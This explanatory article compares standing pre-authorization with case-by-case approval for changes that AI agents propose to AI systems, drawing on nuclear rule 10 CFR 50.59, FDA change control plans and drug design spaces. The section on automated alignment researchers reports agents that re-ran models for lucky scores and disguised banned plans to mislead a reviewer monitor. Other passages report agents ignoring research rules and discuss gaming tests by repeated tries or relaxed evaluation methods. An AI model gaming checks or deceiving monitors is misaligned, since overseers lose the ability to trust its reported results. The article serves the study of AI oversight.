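# Standing pre-authorization and case-by-case approval of changes proposed by AI systems

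## AI systems that propose changes, and two ways of approving them

Case-by-case approval and standing pre-authorization are two ways for people to control changes to a complex system. Case-by-case approval requires a named person or body to agree to each change before anyone makes it. Under standing pre-authorization, the same authority permits in advance every change that meets stated conditions and decides separately only on the rest. US nuclear regulation has used both since 1962 under the rule 10 CFR 50.59, which allows a reactor's operator to make some modifications without asking the regulator first.

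The choice between standing pre-authorization and case-by-case approval now matters in AI development because AI systems propose and carry out many of the changes that developers make to other AI systems. Software agents can produce hundreds of proposals a week, while a team of researchers might bring its managers only a few, so somebody has to decide which proposals a person needs to read.

### What there is to change

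An AI model like those behind Claude or ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training run adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model scores better on some objective. Whoever sets up the run chooses the data, the objective, the amount of computing power (compute) and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

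Pretraining, the first and usually most expensive training run, uses an enormous collection of text to produce a model that can predict text. Fine-tuning is a shorter run that starts from existing weights and shifts the model's behavior with a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program or a second model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in a run, and a long run produces many. A model update replaces the checkpoint in use with another, or changes the instructions and tools around it. Deployment makes a model available for use, either by the public or only by the company's staff.

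All of this is done with files and commands. A fine-tune, for instance, consists of a dataset, a settings file, a training script and a command that sends the job to a cluster of processors. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor and a terminal, can write all four. It can also test the resulting checkpoints and recommend one. It is technically able to release that checkpoint in a public product too, since a release is one more command. Whether it may do so depends on whether its account has permission to run the command and on whose approval the law or company policy requires.

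### How much of the work AI systems do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, into engineering and research. Engineering is easier to measure. Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to an amended stock-market filing reported by the Chinese finance site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average. But the volume of code is a weak measure of progress, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls such figures easy to gather but hard to interpret.

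Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) explains that "led" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people still supervise. Claude "collaborates" on about 90% of the work, doing large pieces under close human direction, and works fully autonomously on none of it.

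Similarly, by mid-August OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, but high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. People still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Agents mostly carry out tasks, but they increasingly help choose what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

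The effect on the overall pace is harder to establish. A small team at METR, an evaluation group, spent 11 weeks on the question for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on clearly defined tasks, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

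On the other side, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents given the questions of real research projects disregarded explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to obtain reviews and how long the paper could be. That is a weakness in research, and arguably a worse one in a system meant to work within limits people set beforehand. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unresolved question whether oversight of AI research can keep pace as the research accelerates.

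### The automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that propose, make and test changes. Each agent, called an "automated alignment researcher", is built on Claude Opus 4.8 and tries to train one fault out of a small open model. The study covered ten faults, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals).

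In each run, four agents first search the literature and write a shared survey of known methods. Five separate researcher agents then work in parallel. Each reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, ranks a few candidate methods, and writes up its first choice as a short paper with the objective, data and settings before it has any results. It then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate evaluator scores the new weights on test questions that the agent never sees, and disqualifies any method that significantly damages general ability. The agent posts the score and repeats the process for up to 48 hours.

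On all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the designers had hidden from the agents. On the seven faults for which experienced human researchers submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. They see it as a division of labor in which agents supply many promising methods and people refine them.

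A smaller experiment in the same study was closer to what a laboratory does with its own products. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to reduce all ten faults at once in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. It could create training data but not invent new training methods. It tested over 50 solutions in around 60 hours. The best scored 65% on an automated audit of behavior, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

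Before any training, a monitor (also Claude Opus 4.8) reads the method's code and passes it only if the method uses no training data distilled from the agent or a frontier model, no benchmark data in any form, and no larger model to generate data. A second monitor checks that the code does what the short paper describes. A pass applies only to the exact code reviewed, so the agent needs a new one if it edits even a line. The evaluator does not score code without a valid pass.

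After each run, another monitor scanned the full record of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, for cheating. It found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent re-ran the same model hoping for a lucky score. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a banned plan. None of the cheating methods became a reported result. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were not trying hard to evade detection, so the figure is weak evidence about agents that do try.

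All ten winning models passed the check on general ability, even though their scores for following instructions fell, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The check had so few test questions that it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it could rule out a collapse but miss a moderate loss. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The company has published the software so that other developers can run it on their own models.

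### Four roles

Any scheme for controlling changes involves up to four jobs: proposing a change, classifying it, approving it, and sometimes inspecting it afterwards. The proposer is the person, company or AI system that would make the change, and the approver has the authority to allow it.

Classification is mainly part of standing pre-authorization. The approver defines an approval envelope, the set of changes that the permission covers, using boundary tests. These are questions or measurements used to decide whether a change is inside the envelope, such as "Does the training code use benchmark data?" Applying the tests to a particular proposal is called scope classification. It requires accuracy but carries no authority, because the classifier only determines whether a change meets the conditions and cannot waive them.

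On this view, the monitor in the alignment study was a classifier, although Chen and colleagues write of it "approving" code. The people who wrote the three constraints and fixed the training budget had already approved every method within those bounds. No one approved the 1,601 methods individually. The study therefore used standing pre-authorization, and every run was inspected afterwards. In a larger operation, inspectors might look only at an audit sample, a random selection of the changes that went ahead without individual approval.

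One party can do several of these jobs. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, proposed the methods, classified them and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating. This overlap does less harm under case-by-case approval, because a person still decides on every change. Under standing pre-authorization, a proposal that the classifier wrongly passes goes ahead without a person deciding on it.

### Approving a change and approving an action

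Developers also control agents at the level of individual actions. About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and, according to Reuters, the company screens every action before the agent carries it out. It made more than a billion screening decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000. That is about 370 decisions a second, which only software can handle, and at least 21,000 blocked actions over the month.

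An action is a single step, such as opening a file or running a command. A change is a lasting difference in a model, or in the data, code and tests that shape it. One fine-tune may take an agent thousands of actions, such as reading a dataset, writing a configuration file or submitting a job, and each can be harmless on its own. A screen on actions could therefore let them all through without anyone considering whether the fine-tune was a good idea. Equally, a manager who approves a training run has not given the agent permission to fetch its data from an unknown website. A laboratory needs controls on both actions and changes, and a good record on one is not evidence about the other.

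### Two hundred changes a week

Suppose that a laboratory's research system proposes 200 changes in a week, and that ten of them deserve individual review. The numbers are invented. The laboratory does not know beforehand which ten they are. Six of the 200 are these:

1. A change to the learning rate in a small experiment. The run takes an hour and nobody will use the resulting model.
2. A new data mix in a scheduled fine-tune. The laboratory has used all the sources before and only the proportions differ.
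3. A new grader for reinforcement learning. The model will learn whatever the grader rewards, including its mistakes.
4. An edit to the tests by which the laboratory judges changes. No model is different the next morning, but every later verdict depends on the edited tests.
5. Removal of a logging step to save compute. The trained model comes out the same, and the record that an inspector would need no longer exists.
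6. A pretraining run with four times the compute of the last one. The new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked and that the existing tests do not look for.

The learning-rate change is one of the 190 that need no individual review. The data-mix change is too, but it is a borderline case because a large enough shift in proportions can alter how a model behaves. The other four changes are among the ten that need individual review.

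Under case-by-case approval, someone at the laboratory makes 200 decisions, or forty every working day, and 190 of them are about changes that did not need review. Under standing pre-authorization, the laboratory tries to write conditions that cover those 190 changes and exclude the other ten. The obvious condition is size, which works for the pretraining run but fails for the logging step, because that step uses less compute after the change than before.

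## How the nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.59 works

Under 10 CFR 50.59, whether a change to a US reactor needs the regulator's approval depends on how it affects the safety analysis the regulator relied on when it licensed the plant, rather than on the size of the change. A plant's engineers can replace a whole valve without asking anyone outside the company, yet they may need a license amendment before they change one number in an earthquake calculation.

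The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), is the approver, and the company that holds the operating license is the proposer. The company's own engineers do the scope classification, an arrangement that drew criticism after a new steam generator leaked at California's San Onofre plant in 2012.

An engineer who wants to change something at a plant first does ordinary engineering to find out whether the change would work and be safe, then turns to 50.59. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), a late draft of the industry handbook NEI 96-07, describes the rule as a threshold for review by the regulator, not as the final judgment of safety. The engineer must determine whether 50.59 governs the change at all, whether the change affects a function that the safety analysis depends on, whether the plant's technical specifications would have to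 change, and whether any of eight criteria applies.

The NRC endorsed the finished handbook in November 2000. Under the NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000), a company that follows the handbook complies with the rule, though it may use another method. A company must check that the handbook's examples fit its plant before relying on them.

### The safety analysis report

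A company that applies for an operating license submits a final safety analysis report. According to the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1998), the proposal that led to the present rule, the report contains a description of the plant, its design bases, its operating limits, and a safety analysis. The design bases are the functions each piece of equipment must perform and the range of values that lets it perform them. For example, a cooling pump's function might be to supply water to a heat exchanger, and the value might be a flow rate in gallons per minute.

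The safety analysis covers a set of imagined events, called design basis events, such as a broken pipe, a loss of outside power or an earthquake. Engineers calculate how the plant would respond to each, using pessimistic assumptions. They typically assume the worst temperatures, pressures and instrument errors that the operating limits allow, plus the failure of the most important piece of active equipment. Much of the analysis concerns three barriers that hold radioactive material in: the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the reactor's cooling system, and the containment building.

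The NRC reviews all this and records why it found each analysis acceptable. The report can serve as the baseline for later changes because, if a change leaves the analysis intact, the NRC's reasons for licensing the plant still hold.

The company's engineers compare a proposed change with the plant as it now stands, not as the NRC first licensed it. The company must update the report periodically, and between updates its engineers must take account of changes already made. This prevents them from overlooking how two recent changes interact, but it also means that no single comparison measures how much the plant has changed from its original design.

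The rule works only if the plant is well described. In *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that put the present rule into law, the NRC refused to extend the rule's new flexibility to gaseous diffusion plants, which enrich uranium. Those plants had a similar rule but much less detailed design records, and the NRC concluded that change control depends on how well people understand the design of what they are changing. This is a reason for caution in copying the rule for AI models, because developers understand the inside of a model far less well than engineers understand a pump.

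### Applicability and screening

Section 50.59 does not cover changes to security plans, emergency plans or quality assurance programs, which each have their own change procedures. Most plants handle changes to fire protection under a separate condition in the license. Maintenance is also outside 50.59. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), written for its inspectors, identifies maintenance as work that returns the plant to its previous configuration. A temporary alteration that supports maintenance counts as maintenance unless the company expects to leave it in place for more than 90 days while the reactor runs.

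If 50.59 governs the proposal, the engineer screens it. The current text, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the government's online eCFR, defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will be accomplished. A design function is one that the safety analyses rely on, or one that supports or affects such a function. The engineer looks for adverse effects, and a proposal that has none "screens out" and needs no further evaluation under the rule.

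In one of the Nuclear Energy Institute's examples, a company wants to replace a globe valve on a drain line with a ball valve, because ball valves leak less. In the safety analysis, the valve's only function is to keep the system sealed when closed. The ball valve does this better, so the change screens out.

Another example is the valves on a plant's accumulators, the tanks that push water into the reactor if it loses coolant. These valves normally stay open. Replacing their motor drive with a different type screens out of a full evaluation if the new drive does everything the old one did and does not harm the electrical supply it shares. Keeping the valves closed and opening them automatically when the pressure falls would need a full evaluation, because the emergency water would then depend on a valve moving at the right moment.

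Screening is harder when the safety analysis report doesn't mention the part being changed. The report may describe a pump but not its bearings, and an engineer who changes the bearings still has to ask whether the pump will perform as described. A change to one system can also affect another. For example, extra heat in an unimportant heat exchanger can leave less cooling for important equipment. The NRC warns that screening a proposal only by searching the report for key words might miss such an effect.

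Engineers must review each change separately unless the changes depend on each other to work. This prevents a company from pairing a change that removes safety margin with one that adds it and presenting the pair as harmless.

A separate check applies to the technical specifications, the part of the license that sets the limits most immediately important to public safety, such as the settings at which protective systems act. Only the NRC can change them, so a proposal that requires a new specification goes to the NRC regardless of the screening result. If a modification involves both new pipes and new protection settings, the company applies for a license amendment for the settings and reviews the pipes under 50.59.

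### The eight criteria

A proposal that survives these checks but affects a design function adversely gets a full evaluation. Under eCFR's text of paragraph (c)(2), the company must obtain a license amendment before it makes a change that would do any of the following:

- (i) cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident in the safety analysis report would occur;
- (ii) cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions in a way the report covers;
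- (iii) cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident in the report;
- (iv) cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an equipment malfunction in the report;
- (v) make possible a type of accident that the report does not cover;
- (vi) make possible an equipment malfunction whose result the report does not cover;
- (vii) exceed or alter a design basis limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
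- (viii) depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses to establish the design bases or in the safety analyses.

"Consequences" here means radiation doses. A change that meets any one criterion needs approval, and a company cannot offset one criterion against another. For example, a change that makes an accident noticeably more frequent needs approval even if it also makes the accident milder.

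The rule gives no numbers for frequency or likelihood. According to the NRC, an increase counts if engineers can discern it and attribute it to the change. A change would fail if it pushed the stress in a pipe above the engineering code's limit or undid a commitment to keep two backup systems separate. In 1998, some companies asked for thresholds based on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chances of severe accidents numerically. The NRC declined because 50.59 rests on design basis events, and such assessments also cover accidents beyond them. However, a 2026 proposal described in ANS's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* would let companies use quantitative risk results.

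Criterion (v) covers accidents that the original analysis would have included if they had been possible then. A new cause of an accident already analyzed does not count as a new type of accident, and neither does a sequence that requires several independent failures. Criterion (vi) concerns the result of a malfunction. Suppose a new pump can fail because of a software error, and the old one could not. If the error would only stop the pump, and the safety analysis already assumes that the pump stops, the result is not new. The engineer must still consider under criterion (ii) whether the pump has become more likely to fail.

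Criterion (vii) sets a fixed limit that a company may not exceed without approval, even slightly. Within that limit, though, the company can use up a good deal of margin. In one of the NRC's examples, a safety analysis report states that a plant's auxiliary pumps will deliver 700 gallons of water a minute to the steam generators after an accident, but a test shows that they can deliver only 500. The company repeats its safety analysis by the same method and finds that 500 is sufficient. If no other requirement prevents it, the company may keep using the pumps and revise the report without approval, even though the new figure is more than a quarter lower.

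A company needs NRC approval to change a barrier's limit, even to make it stricter, because the NRC considers any such change a fundamental alteration of the design.

### From "may be increased" to "more than a minimal increase"

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted the rule in 1962 and revised its criteria in 1968. The revised criteria stood for three decades. Under them, a company needed approval if a change affected the technical specifications or involved an "unreviewed safety question". A change involved such a question if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "may be increased", if a new type of accident or malfunction "may be created", or if a margin of safety "is reduced".

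The word "may" caused trouble because, read literally, it covered every change whose effect was uncertain. A company therefore had to prove that no increase could occur, even when nobody had a reason to expect one. The industry's first handbook, in 1989, was more lenient. The NRC's staff thought the handbook's process was generally sound but would not endorse it, because parts of it did not fit the rule's wording. After a review in 1995, the staff drafted its own guidance, which kept to the literal reading, and published it in 1997 to strong opposition.

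The Nuclear Energy Institute complained that companies were preparing amendment requests for changes with little or no effect on the plant, and that some had dropped beneficial changes to avoid the process. The Institute represents the industry and gives no count of the dropped changes, but it is plausible that a burdensome approval process also deters improvements.

By 1998 the NRC had come to agree with the industry about where the threshold should be, but it maintained that the rule as written did not allow that threshold, so it rewrote the rule. The NRC was concerned that too low a threshold would waste engineers' and reviewers' time on trivial changes, and that too high a threshold could let companies erode safety margins unnoticed, particularly through several successive changes.

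Sixty organizations and individuals commented on the proposal, 35 of them utilities with power reactors, and the NRC issued the final rule on October 4, 1999. The final rule replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase", and "may be created" with "would create". An uncertain effect was enough to send a change to the NRC under the old wording, but now the change goes there only if the engineer has some reason to believe that the increase is real. At the screening stage, an engineer who cannot rule out an adverse effect must still carry out the full evaluation.

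The NRC also removed the phrase "margin of safety." Nobody had defined it, and a reactor has margins at many levels, from the conservative assumptions in a computer model to the strength of a pipe. One option was to control every input to the analyses behind the technical specifications, but that would have made each input as binding as a specification. Many commenters wanted the criterion that used the phrase deleted. The NRC replaced it with criteria (vii) and (viii), which protect the limits on the barriers and the conservatism built into the calculations.

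The NRC also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question" because it had led some companies to conclude that a change they judged safe could not need approval. The purpose of the evaluation was to find changes that might affect the basis of the license, so that the NRC could check them independently. A safe change, such as making a barrier's limit stricter, can still need that check. If a change needs no approval, the company must still establish separately that it is safe. To distinguish whether a change is safe from whether it needs approval, the NRC also shortened "safety evaluation" to "evaluation".

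### How much radiation is a minimal increase?

For radiation doses, the NRC put a number on "minimal" in its guidance, though not in the rule. The 1998 proposal offered three options: a fixed dose increase of 0.5 rem, a sliding scale, and 10% of the margin remaining below the legal limit. Most commenters preferred the 10%. Some wanted 20%, or no review until a plant reached the limit. The NRC rejected waiting until the limit because it wanted the chance to check a company's work before the margin was gone.

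These doses are calculations of what people would receive in an accident. A person at the edge of the site must not receive more than 300 rem to the thyroid, and staff in the control room must not receive more than 5 rem to the whole body. For some accidents, the NRC's reviewers also use a lower guideline, such as 75 rem to the thyroid for a fuel-handling accident.

Let *D* be the present calculated dose, *D′* the dose after the change, *L* the legal limit and *G* the reviewers' guideline, if there is one. The increase is minimal if it meets both of these conditions:

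*D′* − *D* ≤ 0.1 × (*L* − *D*)

*D′* ≤ *G*

The NRC worked through four cases, all of which assume that the method of calculation stays the same:

| Accident | Dose before and after (rem) | Increase | 10% of remaining margin | Guideline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel handling, edge of site | 50 → 70 | 20 | 25 | 75 | Minimal |
| Steam generator tube rupture, edge of site | 25 → 29 | 4 | 27.5 | 30 | Minimal |
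| Fuel handling, edge of site | 25 → 65 | 40 | 27.5 | 75 | Needs approval |
| Loss of coolant, control room | 4 → 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | None given | Needs approval |

The increase from 25 to 65 rem is large enough to need approval, even though it ends at a lower dose than the increase from 50 to 70 rem. The control room increase is the smallest in the table, but it also needs approval because it would use half of the remaining 1 rem of margin.

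The calculations have an error tolerance of about 0.1 rem, so a plant whose calculated dose is already 77 rem, above the guideline of 75, may increase it to 77.1 without approval but not to 77.2.

Some commenters pointed out that lowering a plant's dose can reduce the company's freedom to make later changes without approval. A plant at 50 rem could go to 65 without approval, since the increase of 15 is less than the permitted 25. If it first makes an improvement that lowers the dose to 25, it would need approval to go to 65. This gives the company a mild reason not to make the improvement. However, the rule also prevents the company from reversing the improvement in one step without approval. It gives less protection against many steps, because the calculation starts again from the new dose each time.

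### Why the method of evaluation needs its own control

All these criteria compare a calculated result with a limit or an earlier result. Without criterion (viii), which restricts changes to the calculation method, a company could therefore get almost any change through. It could first adopt a less pessimistic method, enter the improved result in its safety analysis report, and then make a physical change that would have failed under the old method.

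The Nuclear Energy Institute gives the example of a containment building with a design limit of 50 pounds per square inch (psi) and a calculated peak pressure of 45 psi after an accident. If a revised method gives 48 psi, the company may adopt it without approval. If the revised method gives 40 psi, the company generally needs approval, because the lower result leaves more room for later changes even though the building itself is the same.

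Suppose new equipment would add 7 psi to the peak pressure. The old method would give a peak of 52 psi, which is over the limit, so the change would need approval. The relaxed method would give 47 psi, so the change would pass.

The NRC had to distinguish a method from the data it uses. Flows, temperatures and dimensions are inputs because they describe the plant. The mathematical model, the physical constants and the treatment of uncertainty are parts of the method. If a company replaces an instrument, it may enter the new instrument's uncertainty into the calculation and assess the effect under the other seven criteria. But leaving instrument uncertainty out of the calculation changes the method. The earthquake calculation mentioned at the start also involves a change of method. Raising the damping value for pipes (the share of the shaking they are assumed to absorb) from 0.5% to 2% lowers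 the calculated stress without making the pipes stronger.

Companies may revise part of a method without prior NRC approval if the results are cautious or "essentially the same", meaning within the margin of error for that type of analysis. They may also switch to a method the NRC has already approved for the same purpose, provided they adopt all of it, including its conditions, and not just a favorable assumption.

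Five commenters argued in 1998 that controlling methods was unnecessary because the limits were already conservative. The NRC replied that this control had become essential because the agency was relaxing the other criteria. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to leave the matter to guidance, but the NRC judged guidance too weak to ensure that every company did the same thing.

This part of the rule has the closest parallel in an AI laboratory. In the earlier example of 200 changes, the edit to the laboratory's own tests is a change to a method of evaluation.

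### Records, reports and inspection

When a company makes a change without NRC approval after a full evaluation, it must keep a written explanation of why the change did not need approval. The NRC does not accept a checklist. The explanation may be short if the change is minor, but another qualified person must be able to follow the reasoning without consulting the author. It should also identify the documents the engineer examined and the assumptions and judgments the engineer made. The company keeps records of plant changes until the license ends, and records of procedure changes and tests for five years.

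At least every 24 months, the company sends the NRC a report that briefly describes each such change and summarizes its evaluation, so a change may have been in operation for up to two years before it is reported. In 1998 the NRC proposed that companies also describe how each change affected accident probabilities, doses and margins, so that its staff could track the cumulative effect. Many commenters called this burdensome, and the agency dropped the proposal because it considered the existing duty to update the safety analysis report enough.

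NRC inspectors have separate procedures for examining 50.59 evaluations and permanent modifications. If they find that a plant differs from its safety analysis report and nobody evaluated the difference, the NRC can treat it as a violation. Inspection matters most for changes that engineers screened out, because these do not appear in the 24-month reports. The rule itself does not require a record of the screening either, although a plant's quality assurance program should produce one. If an engineer wrongly decides that a change has no adverse effect, the NRC is unlikely to learn of the mistake unless an inspector finds it in the company's files.

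## Ways to define a class of permitted change

Section 50.59 limits a change's consequences, whatever the change is. An approver could instead list the permitted changes, set allowed ranges for parameters, or require the changed system to pass a test. Each kind of limit lets through some changes that a person should have reviewed, so regulators often combine several kinds.

### A list of named changes

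The simplest envelope is a list of permitted changes, such as "rerun a job that crashed, replace a failed processor, fix a spelling mistake in a log message". Deciding whether a change is in scope then mostly means reading the list. A change that nobody thought of stays outside the envelope, and the harm from omitting it is an unnecessary review. A list of forbidden changes is riskier, because anything missing from it goes ahead.

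A list of permitted changes doesn't distinguish between changes that share a name. For example, "fine-tune on an approved dataset" covers both a short run that corrects a model's grammar and a long one that weakens its refusals. Lists also go out of date quickly when agents invent methods. Nobody could have named in advance the 1,601 methods that the automated alignment researchers tried, so the study's designers wrote constraints instead.

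### A range of parameters

The clearest example of a parameter range comes from drug manufacturing. ICH Q8, a guideline from a council of drug regulators and companies that sets common standards, defines a "design space" as the combinations of material properties and process settings that a manufacturer has shown to give a product of good quality. The manufacturer proposes the space and the regulator approves it. After that, moving within the space does not count as a change, but moving outside it normally requires the regulator's approval.

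Suppose a tablet's quality depends on how much water goes into the powder and how long a machine mixes it. The manufacturer makes batches at many combinations of the two settings, measures how fast the tablets dissolve, and maps the region where enough of each tablet dissolves in time. That region is rarely a rectangle, since long mixing may ruin the tablets only when the powder contains a lot of water. For this reason, ICH Q8 does not accept a set of ranges, each tested separately, as a design space.

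The same problem exists in AI training. A laboratory might test high learning rates with 10% new data and low learning rates with 30% new data. Separate permitted ranges for learning rate and share of new data would also allow a high learning rate with 30% new data, which nobody has tested.

Parameter ranges restrict only the parameters they cover. For example, a tablet can contain exactly the right quantity of a contaminated ingredient, and a fine-tuning run can keep every setting within its range while using documents that teach the model something harmful.

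### A limit on consequences

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes classifying changes by their consequences when government agencies use AI to make decisions, for example on disability benefits. An agency normally has to give public notice and take comments before it changes a rule. Caputo argues that doing this for every model update would freeze the technology, but that an update amounts to a new rule if it significantly alters who receives benefits. Only such "material" changes would trigger extra process.

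Caputo suggests four factors for judging whether a change is material:

- **Outcomes:** whether approval and denial rates move by more than a threshold set in advance.
- **Reasoning:** whether different evidence now drives the decisions, such as medical records instead of work history.
- **Populations:** whether the update affects some groups differently, even if overall accuracy improves.
- **Architecture:** whether the agency has replaced the model's basic structure or only retrained it.

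After a material change, the agency would update its public file on the system, give notice and explain the expected effects. This process has fewer requirements than a full rulemaking.

Outcomes are the easiest of the four to check, because the agency can run the old and new models on the same past cases. For reasoning, Caputo suggests comparing the models' internal activity on a fixed set of cases. But almost any retraining alters that activity, so somebody would still have to decide how much difference matters. Architecture is a named change rather than a consequence, and is useful here because a new structure makes the consequences harder to predict.

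A limit on consequences can cover changes that nobody has thought of, which a list of changes cannot. But it misses consequences that nobody thought to look for, and applying it requires predicting what a change will do. Engineers can calculate the flow through a new pump before they install it, but AI developers usually have to train the model to find out what a fine-tune does.

### A test that the changed system must pass

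A test measures the effects of a change instead of forecasting them. Because it comes after the change, it can control whether people use a new model but not whether anyone trains it. The test comes too late if the training run itself is dangerous, perhaps because the model can reach the internet during the run.

A change can pass a test and still make a system worse at something the test does not measure. In the alignment study, some models passed the check on general ability even though they had become noticeably worse at following instructions. A pass mark also fails to register changes in performance that stay above it. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) gives a simplified grading scheme whose top level begins at an accuracy of 0.9. A system that slips from 0.99 to 0.91 would keep its top grade while making nine times as many errors.

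Repetition also weakens tests. If a worthless change has a 5% chance of passing by luck, an agent that tries 100 such changes will get about five passes, and it may report only those.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines all four kinds of boundary for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer must generally apply to the agency again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Congress enacted an alternative in December 2022, according to the FDA's notice of the guidance. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device, and if the agency authorizes both, it can make the changes in the plan without applying again.

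FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that a plan for a device that uses AI should contain a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The August 2025 reissue of this final guidance keeps the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers need not submit a plan.

In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same type, accepting images from new scanner models, and improving performance for a subgroup of the device's existing patients. The manufacturer also states whether software or a person will apply each update, and whether every device will receive the same one. For automatic updates,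 the agency suggests limiting how far they may go.

The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update, and it sets in advance the criteria each change must meet. The people developing the model must not have access to the test data. If the manufacturer plans to reuse test data, the FDA wants it to explain how it will keep its developers from learning too much about them. The evaluation compares the modified device with both the original and the most recent version. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not make the change. It may test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

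In the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the device after each change with the unmodified device, weighs benefits against risks, and considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. The manufacturer does this once, before the FDA authorizes the plan.

Some changes still need a new application:

- a significant change that the description does not include;
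- a change that the description includes but the manufacturer carries out by a different method;
- in general, a change to the plan itself.

A change listed in a plan can still need a new application if the manufacturer departs from the plan's method. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different reference standard (the set of answers it treats as correct) from the one in the protocol. The change therefore needs a new application. Like the nuclear rule's control of evaluation methods, this requirement prevents a company from changing how a result is judged and then approving the result itself.

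The plan also applies only to one version of the device. FDA staff explained in a webinar on the guidance (*Final Guidance*, 2025) that a manufacturer that makes a significant change the plan doesn't cover must apply again, and must include the plan in that application if it wants to keep one.

### An alarm that learned to predict

Another of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that monitors signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity, the share of real episodes the software detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

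In one scenario, the retrained model gives significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the label, informs users, documents the change and releases it without a new application.

In the other example, retraining leaves the false alarm rate and sensitivity unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to add this to the device's stated uses, which requires a new application because the plan did not include the new use or any method for testing predictions.

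The manufacturer in this example notices the ability and wants to advertise it. The example does not cover a manufacturer that never looks for such abilities. That gap may be tolerable for a bedside alarm, which doctors use for one purpose. But users of a general-purpose model can find and exploit abilities that its developer never advertised, so the developer cannot use its own claims about the model to set the limits of permitted change.

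These plans limit permitted changes largely by holding the device to a narrow purpose. The FDA requires every change in a plan to stay within the device's intended use, because it would have difficulty assessing most changes of use in advance. Other regulators take the same position. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) calls for plans that are "focused and bounded" and stay within the software's original purpose.

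### "Pre-determined" changes in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies a similar idea to AI systems it classes as high-risk, in medicine and elsewhere. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, a later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", which means either that it changes the system's intended purpose or that it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment.

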